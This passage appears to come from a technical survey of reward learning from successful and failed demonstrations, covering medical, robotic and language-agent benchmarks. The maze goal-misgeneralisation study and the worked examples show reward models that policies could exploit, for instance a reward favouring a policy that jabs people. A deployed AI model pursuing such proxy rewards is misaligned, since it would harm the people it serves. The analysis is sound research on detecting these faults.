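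The pairing creates another problem, because a patient who was never at risk also counts as better than one who arrived in danger. Islam separates the two risk levels when he estimates how typical an action is, but not when he forms the pairs. If one set has more high-risk patients than the other, the reward can reflect how ill patients were on arrival.

He tested the method on records from Christiana Care and the Mayo Clinic, and on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. A fourth data set came from a computer tutor for probability and was labelled by how much each student's test score improved. The tests measured how well the learned policy predicted the recorded decisions, not whether it would reduce cases of shock.

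One ablation removed the negative set, so the reward was learned from positives alone. The table compares it with the full method and with THEMES, an earlier method that does not learn from pairs of successes and failures. The Jaccard score measures the overlap between predicted and recorded decisions at a fixed cut-off. The AUC measures how well the predictions rank the decisions, regardless of the cut-off.

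| Data | Jaccard: full | Jaccard: no negatives | Jaccard: THEMES | AUC: full | AUC: no negatives | AUC: THEMES |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.794 | 0.540 | 0.744 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.645 |
| Christiana Care | 0.605 | 0.468 | 0.517 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.614 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.890 | 0.776 | 0.883 | 0.934 | 0.867 | 0.935 |
| Tutoring | 0.633 | 0.623 | 0.617 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.868 |

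Islam concludes that the negative set contributes substantially, and removing it does sharply lower the Jaccard scores for the hospital data. But the scores fall well below those of THEMES, which makes no comparison with a negative set. Two other ablations caused almost the same drop. One replaced the credit for single decisions with one quality rank per record, and the other stopped giving extra weight to states in which successful and failed cases involved different actions. They scored 0.558 and 0.545 respectively on the Mayo data. The parts may work only in combination, but the drop cannot simply measure what the negative set adds.

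The AUC changes much less. On the Mayo and Christiana Care data it falls by about 0.015, less than the variation between random splits. The tutoring results barely change, which Islam attributes to each student making only ten decisions. None of the ablations removes just one of the two groups of deteriorating patients, so the experiments cannot show whether mixing them helped or hurt.

### Known failures and unlabelled recordings

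Sometimes only the failures are labelled. People report accidents and toxic chatbot replies, for example, while most ordinary driving and conversation goes unreviewed. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) studies this case with 50 trajectories known to be unsafe and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some unsafe.

Both sets came from benchmark recordings of simulated robots, with the rewards and safety costs hidden. All the trajectories had high returns, but the unsafe ones had safety costs in the top quarter and the safe ones had costs in the bottom quarter. The unsafe trajectories, which serve as the negatives, are therefore all competent, with no inaction or clumsy attempts among them. The two sets also differ widely in cost. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the average cost was 325 for unsafe trajectories and 12 for safe ones.

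As one baseline, the researchers adapted T-REX by assuming that every unlabelled trajectory is better than every unsafe one. This is wrong for many pairs, but the errors need not ruin the ranking. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe and the rest come from the same source as the known unsafe ones. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a trajectory's frequency among safe trajectories to its frequency among unsafe ones, the best-fitting score is

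$$\log(\alpha\rho+1-\alpha).$$

The score rises with $\rho$, so the wrong labels preserve the order of the trajectories but compress their scores. With $\alpha=0.5$, a trajectory that is ten times as common among the safe trajectories scores 1.70 instead of 2.30. With only 250 trajectories, though, the wrong labels also add noise to the fit.

SafeMIL tries to reduce that noise by comparing groups of trajectories, called bags. A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its $K$ trajectories. The loss for a bag $B_N$ of unsafe trajectories and a bag $B_U$ of unlabelled ones is

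$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\text{score}(B_N)-\text{score}(B_U)\big).$$

If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a bag of $K$ of them contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. For $\alpha = 0.2$, this is 20% for a single trajectory, 83% for a bag of eight and almost 100% for the bags of 128 in the main experiments. If all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost, one safe trajectory gives the unlabelled bag a lower average cost than a bag of only unsafe ones. The policy then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving more weight to those with a low estimated cost.

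The next table shows the average safety cost of the trained policies. Lower is better, and zero is the cost of a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs.

| Task | Imitating all unlabelled data | T-REX baseline | SafeMIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling near a boundary | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
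| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL did much better on the speed-limit tasks and somewhat better at reaching goals. The method using the simpler T-REX assumption did better on the other two tasks, by a wide margin on the one that involves circling near a boundary. The policies' returns were broadly similar, so neither method achieved its lower costs by giving up most of the task. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

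The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bags, because the two methods also differ in how they turn scores into imitation weights. Burnwal and colleagues varied the bag size from 1 to 128 on two tasks. Larger bags clearly lowered the cost on the swimmer task but had a small and inconsistent effect on the goal-reaching task.

### A language model as judge

All these methods need some existing fact about each recording, but a language model can instead compare recordings against a description of the goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to separate an intended goal from a proxy that had coincided with it in training.

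In their maze game, a mouse earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is always near the upper right corner during training, the mouse learns to go to that corner and keeps going there when the cheese is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers varied the size of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. In a larger region, the cheese is near the corner less often.

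The researchers trained the mouse on the game's reward for two thirds of 75 million steps, then paused. They showed 300 of its runs to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, and asked how the behaviour might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then recorded 158 runs in mazes with the cheese in random places. They formed 1,800 pairs of these runs, each from mazes of the same size, and asked GPT-4 to choose the better run in each pair.

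A run that reached the corner perfectly could therefore lose because GPT-4 judged that it missed the cheese. The model's answers also depended on the order of the runs. It chose the second run in 56% of cases and the first in 43%, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Since GPT-4 declared a tie only about 1% of the time, most ties in the final data must come from contradictory answers rather than runs of equal quality.

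When a reward model fitted to these preferences predicted a clear winner, its prediction matched GPT-4's at least 95% of the time, but it identified only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. The mouse then finished its training in the original mazes with this reward instead of the game's own reward.

The method did better than training on the game's reward throughout when tested on random cheese locations for seven region sizes, and equally well for three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were almost the same behaviour. Mixing the two rewards equally gave no improvement for regions smaller than size 4. Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that the occasional penalties for heading to the corner were too weak compared with the game's reward to have an effect.

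They also found that GPT-4 could tell whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. They take this as a sign that a model can supervise tasks it cannot do. The evidence is modest, because half the test paths reached the cheese, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A simple program could also have checked the paths exactly. Language models have improved greatly since, so 77% is a poor guide to what a current judge could do.

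### Order inside the sets

Knowing which set a trajectory belongs to may be enough to identify the best behaviour but not to tell a minor failure from a serious one. Brown and colleagues prove that a reward can rank the correct policy first yet give equal returns to two other policies, even though one is far worse than the other. Adding a preference between those two policies corrects the reward.

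Most of the methods above do not supply such preferences. D-REX does not rank trajectories with the same amount of noise against each other, even if one spills a morsel and another hits the person. Ibarz and colleagues' assumption does not rank one demonstration above another. Islam has quality estimates for individual records but uses them only as weights, so they affect how much a comparison counts but not which record is preferred. None of Islam's pairs compares a patient who stayed at risk with one who deteriorated unexpectedly. SafeMIL's theory goes further and assumes that all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost, which removes the distinction between slight and grave violations.

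GPT-4 could have ranked two failed runs, for instance by how close each came to the cheese. But the averaged labels do not distinguish two equally good runs from two that GPT-4 judged inconsistently, and the loss pulls their scores together in both cases.

T-REX needs a strict order, which may not exist. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give the example of demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. They also prove that a ranking can produce a wrong reward even when an order exists. In some data sets they construct, the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal by a fixed amount under the reward learned from the ranking. Their method instead uses an upper limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal, and on the same data sets it comes arbitrarily close to a correct reward.

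## Making negatives by altering or mismatching successful behaviour

A negative set needs recordings of failed behaviour, but people who collect robot data mostly record successful demonstrations. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million recordings to train a general reward model for robots that handle objects. Only about 13% of the recordings came from collections that mix failures with successes, and nearly three quarters of those were simulated.

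Recorded failures are also hard to label. For an expert demonstration, a program can assume that progress rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a failed attempt, progress may rise, stall and fall, so someone would have to label it frame by frame. The judgement that an attempt failed may also be wrong. In one of the collections, where software proposed the tasks and judged the results, some tasks were impossible, others were already finished in the first frame, and some results were misjudged. The researchers' filter discarded 45% of that collection.

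Other failures are too easy to reject. A reward model learns little from an arm that never moves about how to recognise a spoon that stops a centimetre short of the mouth as a failure. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin barely affect training, so thousands of obvious failures may add very little.

Designers can make negative examples by altering a recording of successful behaviour or by pairing it with an instruction that it does not fulfil. Nobody has to judge the result, because the designer knows what is wrong with it.

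### Three sources of pairs

Robometer, the reward model of Liang and colleagues, takes a written instruction and a video and estimates at each frame how much of the task the robot has completed. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a network with about four billion parameters that processes images and text. Its training pairs come from three sources.

| Source | Preferred video | Rejected video |
|---|---|---|
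| Recorded failure | A success, or an attempt with a higher progress score | A failed or less complete attempt at the same task |
| Instruction mismatch | A video of the task in the instruction | A video of a different task |
| Rewinding | Part of a successful video, played forwards | The same part played backwards, or forwards and then partly backwards |

Gently feeding a person is a success under the instruction "feed the person" but a negative under "wipe the person's mouth". Rewinding the behaviour makes another negative, in which the spoon reaches the mouth and then moves away. Liang and colleagues regard undoing progress in this way as a common failure in reinforcement learning.

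Mismatched instructions stop the model from rewarding competent movement that doesn't match the instruction, because the same video can be preferred under one instruction and rejected under another. But if the two videos in a pair always came from different laboratories, the model might be able to identify the matching video from the table or camera angle alone. Half of the mismatched pairs therefore use two videos from the same collection.

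Each training video has eight frames, evenly spaced between a random start and end, so that length cannot serve as a sign of quality. To give a reward at each step, a program reruns the model on a sample of the frames so far.

The training loss is the sum of three parts with equal weight:

$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}.$$

The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy. The progress loss applies to one video of the pair. In a complete success, frame $t$ of $T$ has a target of $t/T$, so frame 6 of 8 has a target of 0.75. The target falls during a rewound stretch and is zero throughout a video of the wrong task. Recorded failures without a progress label don't contribute to this loss but still appear in comparisons. The success loss trains the model to predict whether the task is complete at each frame.

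### Comparing two videos jointly

Although it is trained with this loss, Robometer's preference model is not a Bradley-Terry model, because it doesn't score each video separately. The network processes both videos together, and an output layer called the preference head produces a single preference probability for the pair. This lets the network compare details directly, such as where each gripper closed. But without separate scores, its preferences could be circular, with video A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

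Joint comparison suits altered recordings because a rewound video and the video it is compared with come from the same recording, so they are not the independent samples that the log density ratio result requires.

A policy's reward comes from the progress estimates, not the preference head's output, so the comparisons affect the reward only through the layers that all the outputs share.

Liang and colleagues also trained a version with a Bradley-Terry loss and a separate score for each video. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Tau was 0.64 with joint comparison and 0.33 with the Bradley-Terry loss. The difference is large, but the network was designed to process two videos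 at once, so this result is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry loss in other reward models.

### What each kind of negative contributes

The researchers then removed one source of pairs at a time. They tested the resulting models on several hundred recordings from six real scenes outside the training data, and on unfamiliar tasks in the LIBERO simulator. The gap is the average final reward for successes minus the average for failures.

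| Training pairs | Ranking, real | Ranking, simulated | Gap, real | Gap, simulated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three sources | 0.643 | 0.919 | 0.320 | 0.455 |
| No recorded failures | 0.585 | 0.890 | 0.235 | 0.413 |
| No instruction mismatch | 0.560 | 0.903 | 0.260 | 0.362 |
| No rewinding | 0.480 | 0.815 | 0.150 | 0.241 |

Removing rewinding hurt performance the most on every measure. But rewound videos are also the main source of progress targets that fall over time. Without them, progress rises from the first frame to the last in nearly every video that matches its instruction, so the model could do well in training by estimating how late each frame comes. The ablation therefore cannot separate the value of the comparisons from the value of the falling targets.

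Another experiment added the kinds of training data one at a time. A model trained only on progress in successful videos ranked the real attempts with a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons made from successes alone raised this to 0.54, and adding recorded failures raised it to 0.64, so the manufactured negatives brought most of the improvement. The 0.54 differs from the 0.585 that a similar model reached in the table, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

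In the simulator, the corresponding figures were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92, so failures added more there. However, the researchers made the simulated failures for both training and testing by replaying demonstrations with random noise. Part of the gain may therefore come from recognising the effects of that noise.

The best competing model, RoboReward-4B, ranked the real attempts with a tau of 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so most of its lead depends on its larger training set.

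Its preference head chose the right video in 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks, but in 82.5% of pairs that showed attempts of different quality. Mismatched instructions are therefore useful but fairly easy negatives, and a model could reject nearly all of them and still be unreliable at recognising a spill.

Real failures from the setting of interest are still valuable. Further training on recordings from RoboFAC, a collection of mostly robot failures, raised Robometer's tau on RoboFAC from 0.44 to 0.80. The original Qwen network reached only 0.10 after the same training, so the recordings helped far more when the model had already learned from the other comparisons.

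### Results on robots

Better rankings are useful only if they lead to better behaviour. In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. Its initial policy succeeded in 20% of trials. About 40 minutes of reinforcement learning raised this to 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. In a harder task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then cover it with the lid. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

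Each percentage comes from 20 trials. The difference on the bowl task, 17 successes against 11, could be due to chance, but the difference on the corn task, 14 against 4, is more convincing.

RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm moved the wrong object. During training on the bowl task, 45 of its success detections were false and 6 were true, whereas all 18 of Robometer's were true. RoboReward was also trained with mismatched instructions, so using them cannot by itself explain the difference.

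In a separate test, policies trained on a fixed mixture of expert and poor recordings succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative. As a failure detector, Robometer caught 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 30% of successes, averaged over seven tasks. RoboReward caught 69% of failures and wrongly flagged 37% of successes.

Liang and colleagues caution that the model may not have learned to recognise rare or subtle failures. It also doesn't measure force directly, so a spoon pressed too hard against a cheek might look like gentle feeding until the harm became visible.

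### Faults in the work of language-model agents

Language-model agents can also fail in ways that look competent. Such an agent answers a request by calling tools, such as a search service or a calculator. Its trajectory consists of the user's messages, its own text, the tool calls and their results. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can tell good trajectories from plausible bad ones. It contains 1,171 pairs: 484 on planning, 361 on recovery from errors, 275 in which the available tools do not help, and 51 on refusing harmful requests.

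The researchers obtained bad trajectories in three ways:

- **Natural failures.** They ran several language models on the same tasks with different prompts and settings, and kept the mistakes that occurred.
- **Rule-based corruption.** A program dropped a budget limit, introduced an arithmetic mistake, swapped one item for another or repeated a failed tool call without changing it.
- **Minimal edits.** A language model rewrote a small part of the agent's text in a high-scoring trajectory to introduce one fault. The tool calls and their results stayed the same.

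If a user has lowered their budget, a minimal edit might make the agent recommend a flight that fits the original budget but exceeds the new one. The search records would still be correct, and the answer would read just as well.

Natural runs make up 70% of the trajectories, minimal edits probably about 22%, and rule-based corruptions 8%. These shares appear to include the preferred trajectories, so edits and corruptions probably make up a larger share of the rejected ones.

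Three language-model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and a further review dealt with serious disagreements. The researchers then formed pairs and kept only those for which a direct comparison gave the same winner. Two people also judged 291 pairs independently. Their agreement with each other (not with the benchmark's labels), corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals, where 1 is perfect.

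The preferred trajectory is not always good. In one pair, a user asks about an approaching storm, but the agent has only tools for finding wallpaper. In both trajectories, the agent wrongly offers to look up the weather with other tools. In the rejected one, the agent also asks which weather website the user prefers, falsely implying that it can open the site.

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators. Six were scalar reward models, which score each trajectory separately. Three were generative reward models, trained to compare two trajectories and write a critique, and twelve were general language models given the same task. The table shows the percentage of pairs that some of these evaluators judged correctly. The planning column averages four groups, and the overall average weights each of those groups and each of the other three families equally.

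| Evaluator | Type | Planning | Recovery | Unhelpful tools | Refusal | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-Plus | General | 74.1 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 72.3 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 65.6 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | General | 64.0 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 66.9 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 |
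| RRM-32B | Generative | 69.1 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.2 8B | General | 50.8 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 |

No evaluator was best at everything. GPT-5 scored highest on refusals but did slightly worse than guessing on the hardest planning group. The scalar models scored between 49% and 59% on refusals, and with only 51 pairs, those scores are indistinguishable from guessing. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the differences between families are more informative than the absolute scores.

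Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It dropped sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. The accuracy of the general language models dropped most, probably because their input contains both trajectories. But few pairs can have been this long, because no single trajectory exceeds 30,000 tokens and the average is about 6,500 even in the group with the longest ones.

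Scores were higher on trajectories of 16 to 20 turns than on the shortest or longest ones. The judges that compared pairs scored 60% on trajectories of up to five turns, 72% at 16 to 20 turns and 66% beyond 30, while scalar models scored 57%, 65% and 52%. Most of the shortest trajectories involve unhelpful tools, so the low scores on them may reflect the task more than the length.

Evaluators also made recurring mistakes. They tended to favour unnecessary tool calls over a direct answer and to credit retries of a failed call even if nothing had changed. When a user revised a request, weaker evaluators often preferred the trajectory that completed the original plan.

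To test whether the evaluators were useful in practice, Wang and colleagues used five of them to pick the best of four attempts by another agent on a separate tool-use benchmark. Picking at random scored 49.3, and always picking the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, while Llama 3.2 8B, which was near chance on Plan-RewardBench, scored only 49.4.

### Surface cues and traces of editing

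Altering a recording of successful behaviour avoids many accidental differences between the positive and the negative. A rewound video shows the same robot, table and lighting as the original, so the reward model cannot use them to tell the two apart. Unrelated successes and failures may differ in these details, and obvious failures may differ from successes in so many ways that the reward model can separate them without learning the intended distinction.

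However, a reward model can learn to detect the alteration itself. When a video of someone being fed is played backwards, the food leaves the person's mouth and returns to the spoon. No real failure looks like that, but a model could reduce its loss by detecting impossible motion. A video that runs forwards and then backwards may also contain identical frames, which are another cue. An edited text might contain a phrase typical of the model that edited it, or a sentence that no longer fits the tool results.

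Suppose editing leaves a trace that appears in 22% of negatives and 0.1% of positives, and nothing else distinguishes the two sets. A trajectory with the trace then has a log density ratio of $\log(0.001/0.22)\approx-5.4$, regardless of how serious its fault is. If an agent later makes the same mistake on its own, its trajectory lacks the trace and avoids this penalty. The size of the penalty also depends on what share of the negatives the designer edited.

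Training on rewound videos improved Robometer's ranking of real failures, which were not rewound, from 0.48 to 0.64. The model must therefore have learned something besides the traces of rewinding that carries over to ordinary mistakes, although the experiment does not show how much of its training went into recognising reversed video.

Plan-RewardBench provides less evidence. Wang and colleagues discarded edits that left obvious signs in format or length, but they did not test whether a model could identify the remaining edits or report accuracy separately for each source of negatives. In most groups, the average input lengths of preferred and rejected trajectories are within about 5% of each other, but in the refusal group, rejected inputs are 83% longer on average.

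A designer could make the trace left by editing less informative by editing positives too, for example by having the same language model rephrase good trajectories without making them worse. If the trace then appeared in 22% of both positives and negatives, it would contribute nothing to the log density ratio. The designer would still need to test on natural failures, because harmful and harmless edits may leave different traces.

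Manufactured negatives can also be false negatives, meaning they show the intended behaviour. Stirring a pot looks much the same backwards, so a rewound video may still show good stirring. Robometer's data include both long tasks, such as putting all the oranges in a basket, and their parts, such as picking up an orange. A video of the long task may therefore count as a mismatch for the instruction to pick up an orange, even though it shows an orange being picked up.

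In a physical task, people can stage near-successes instead of editing successful examples. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) did this for four assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot. For each task, it used about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 negatives from short recordings of a person controlling the robot. The negatives deliberately included parts that were only partly inserted, tilted or, for the memory module, touching the wrong slot.

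Johannsmeier and Narang trained a single-image classifier instead of a preference model. The robot received a reward of 1 if the classifier's output exceeded 0.85, and 0 otherwise. If the classifier accepted a half-inserted module, the robot could learn to stop there. They credit the near-successes in the training data with reducing such errors. This is plausible, but they did not train a classifier without near-successes for comparison.

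Staged images can still have wrong labels. The operator held down a button to mark success, and every other frame counted as a negative. Any frame taken after the part was in place but before the operator pressed the button was therefore a false negative, and would have looked almost identical to the positives that followed.

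## When the negatives are of many kinds

A negative set usually contains more than one kind of failure. A set of failed feeding attempts, for example, will include some where the arm never moved, some where the spoon tipped, and perhaps one where the spoon struck the person. Set-based training gives them all the same label. A reward model trained this way can separate intended behaviour from the negatives well overall and still badly misjudge one kind of failure.

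### The score against a mixture

Let $p_k(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ among failures of kind $k$, and let $w_k$ be that kind's share of the negative set. The negative distribution is then a weighted mixture,

$$p_-(\tau)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(\tau),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

If the designer trained against kind $k$ alone, the best-fitting score would be the log density ratio $s_k(\tau)=\log\big(p_+(\tau)/p_k(\tau)\big)$. Against the mixture, it is

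$$s(\tau)=-\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{-s_k(\tau)}.$$

The kinds with the lowest $s_k$ contribute most to the sum, so $s$ behaves like a softened minimum. A trajectory scores low if it is typical of any one kind of failure, provided that this kind is common enough. Two bounds make this precise:

$$\min_k s_k(\tau)\;\le\; s(\tau)\;\le\;\min_k\left[s_k(\tau)+\log\frac{1}{w_k}\right].$$

Replacing every $s_k$ in the sum with the smallest one gives the lower bound, and keeping only one term gives the upper bound. Mixing can therefore raise a trajectory's score above $s_k$ by at most $\log(1/w_k)$. This limit is 0.69 for a kind that makes up half of the negatives and 4.6 for one that makes up 1%.

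The formula leads to four limits on what the reward model can learn. The worked examples that follow are illustrations with invented figures.

### Common failures score lower than harmful ones

Let behaviour A be feeding the person gently, B never moving the arm, and C jabbing the person's cheek. Whoever sorted the recordings made some mistakes, so all three behaviours occur in both sets. The last two columns show the results if the designer changes the mix of negatives so that B and C are equally common.

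| Behaviour | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Score | New share of negatives | New score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, gentle feed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| B, no movement | 0.05 | 0.85 | −2.83 | 0.45 | −2.20 |
| C, jab | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −2.20 |

With the original mix, the jab scores well above inaction, so the model gives it a 94% chance of being preferred. These scores are the correct log density ratios, since jabs are equally common in both sets.

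The order of B and C matters whenever a policy cannot succeed every time, even though the gentle feed scores highest in either case. Suppose a cautious policy feeds gently in 70% of attempts and otherwise stays still, while a bold one feeds gently in 50% and otherwise jabs. The cautious policy scores 0.69 on average and the bold one 1.10, so training would favour the bold policy, which feeds less often and hurts people more.

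Equalising the negatives reverses that choice, with averages of 0.88 and 0. But B and C now tie, so the reward depends only on how often the policy succeeds. A policy that feeds gently in 71% of attempts and jabs in the rest would score higher than the cautious one. The model will learn that a jab is worse than inaction only if the designer deliberately makes the shares reflect severity.

If the positives contained no B or C, both exact scores would be minus infinity. In a fitted model, regularisation would keep them finite, and B would typically score lower than C because it appears in 17 times as many pairs.

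Frequency can also make a fit wrong even when every comparison is right. To prove their result about rankings, Kim and colleagues construct a choice among three actions, the first of which is best. One demonstrator always takes it. Two mediocre demonstrators nearly always take the second action, and a bad one always takes the third. The data contain three comparisons, which rank each of the first three demonstrators above the bad one. The rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so giving more to one action leaves less for the others. The Bradley-Terry fit gives everything to the second action and nothing to the first, because two of the three comparisons favour the second. The example depends on this fixed total and on the absence of comparisons between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones, which set-based data also lack by design.

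In a real example of pooled failures, Islam puts the medical records of two groups of patients who went into shock into one negative set. He prefers the pairwise loss to one that separately raises the likelihood of the positive records and lowers that of the negative ones, because the latter needs a tuning constant to balance the two aims. The pairwise loss avoids that constant, but it leaves a similar choice about how much each group of negatives should count. A group with more patients forms more pairs and so has more influence on the reward, unless the weights on individual records happen to compensate.

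### Faults on opposite sides

A vehicle should drive at 50 km/h. In 90% of the negatives it drives at 20, and in the other 10% it drives at 80. Suppose the reward is a weight $w$ times the speed. A positive then leads a slow negative by $30w$ and trails a fast one by the same amount, so the average loss per pair is

$$L=-0.9\log\sigma(30w)-0.1\log\sigma(-30w).$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(30w)=0.9$, which gives $w=\log(9)/30\approx0.073$. The model then orders 90% of the pairs correctly, and its loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 it would have if it gave every pair a probability of 0.5. But it also gives a probability of 0.9 that 80 is preferred to 50, so a policy trained on this reward would drive as fast as it could.

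The fast negatives do not correct the model because the slow negatives exactly cancel their effect on the gradient. The model ranks each pair with a fast negative in the wrong order, and each such pair pushes the weight down by 0.9 times the speed difference. The model ranks each pair with a slow negative in the right order, and each of these pushes the weight up by only 0.1 times the speed difference, but there are nine times as many of them. More data in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.073 more precise.

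Accuracy on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem either if those pairs had the same mix. If 90% of the vehicle's later failures were speeding, accuracy would drop from 90% to 10%. Training on equal numbers of slow and fast negatives would give a weight of zero, so the model would not reward speeding, but it could not rank anything either. The solution here is a better feature. If the reward is minus the squared distance from 50, the model can order every pair correctly, whatever the mix.

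The feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the person's head had a similar fault. Its learned reward depended on a signed distance instead of an absolute one.

Islam's reward is also linear, but in a different sense, because it has a separate parameter for each combination of a patient-state cluster and a treatment cluster. It can therefore penalise both too little and too much treatment for similar patients, but only if the clustering puts the two faults in different clusters.

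A model can also fail on a rare kind that it is capable of handling. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) studies classifiers whose labels each cover a common and a rare subclass. For linear models trained with a regularised logistic loss, it describes a family of data distributions in which accuracy on the worst subclass falls towards zero in proportion to the rare subclasses' share. A linear model can achieve nearly perfect accuracy on every subclass of the same data, and training that focuses on the worst group produces such a model. Ordinary training does not, because it minimises the average loss. A more flexible network therefore removes the cause of failure in the speed example, but not this one.

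Language-model agents often have opposite faults. In the refusal tasks of Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues distinguish a good refusal from both unsafe compliance and refusal of harmless requests. A reward that only rises or only falls with willingness to help cannot penalise both faults. This limitation could explain why the scalar reward models scored only 49 to 59% on these tasks. However, the recovery tasks also have opposite faults, such as blindly repeating a failed call and giving up too early, and the best scalar model scored 75% on them. Opposite faults alone therefore do not explain the poor results on refusals.

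### Failures that no single step reveals

The patrol robot from the earlier example should turn left or right with equal probability. Suppose half the negatives come from robots that turn left 90% of the time, and half from robots that turn left 10% of the time. The shares of each two-turn route are as follows.

| Route | Positives | Left-turners | Right-turners | Mixed negatives | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
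| Left, left | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.49 |
| Left, right | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Right, left | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Right, right | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | −0.49 |

No pair of rewards for left and right turns can add up to these scores. The sum for a mixed route lies halfway between the sums for the two uniform routes, so it cannot exceed both.

No sum of per-step rewards does better than chance on this data, even if the reward for a turn can vary with time. Swapping left and right throughout leaves both the positive and the mixed negative distribution unchanged, so swapping a model's rewards for left and right doesn't change its accuracy. But swapping the rewards also reverses the order of every pair that is not a tie, so the accuracy must be exactly 50%, counting ties as half right. The loss is therefore lowest when left and right have the same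 reward.

Per-step rewards work well against either kind of robot alone, putting the positive first in 80% of two-turn pairs, again counting ties as half. The difficulty comes only from mixing the two kinds, because the log density ratio against each kind is a sum over steps but the logarithm of the mixture's density is not.

Recording the previous turn in the state fixes the example. The reward can then depend on whether the robot repeats its last turn (−0.49) or changes direction (1.02), and for two turns this reproduces the scores exactly. Over ten turns, this reward ranks the positive first about 90% of the time. It no longer matches the scores exactly, because after several turns the numbers of left and right turns so far are more informative than the last turn. If the state included both counts, the summed reward would match the scores exactly for any number of turns.

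Even an exact score would be a poor guide for a policy. A robot that always alternated between left and right would follow a completely predictable route, yet it would earn 1.02 for every turn after the first, far more than the intended robot's average of 0.26.

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) criticises earlier safety methods for dividing the penalty for a harmful outcome among single steps. In one of its simulated tasks, an agent heats a group of rooms without knowing that one contains servers. Two or three consecutive steps above 21 °C in that room count as mild harm and four or more as severe harm, while isolated hot steps are harmless. A penalty of 1 for every hot step would give −4 to a trajectory with four isolated hot steps and −2 to one with two in a row, so the harmless trajectory would score lower than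 the harmful one. As with the patrol robot, per-step penalties could rank the two correctly only if the state recorded what came just before.

Their other example of harm that depends on the whole trajectory is easier to capture with a sum of per-step rewards. A moving agent causes no harm if it spends fewer than two steps in a dirty zone, mild harm at two or three, and severe harm at four or more. A fixed penalty for each step in the zone ranks these trajectories correctly, but it doesn't show where acceptable behaviour ends.

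For both tasks, Low and colleagues trained a recurrent network to classify whole trajectories as no harm, mild harm or severe harm. It was right about 99% of the time, but needed almost 200,000 labelled trajectories. Labelling that many is practical with a rule but expensive with people. Low and colleagues chose the network over adding history to the state because a larger state can make the agent's main task harder to compute, and the designer would have to know in advance which kinds of harm to track.

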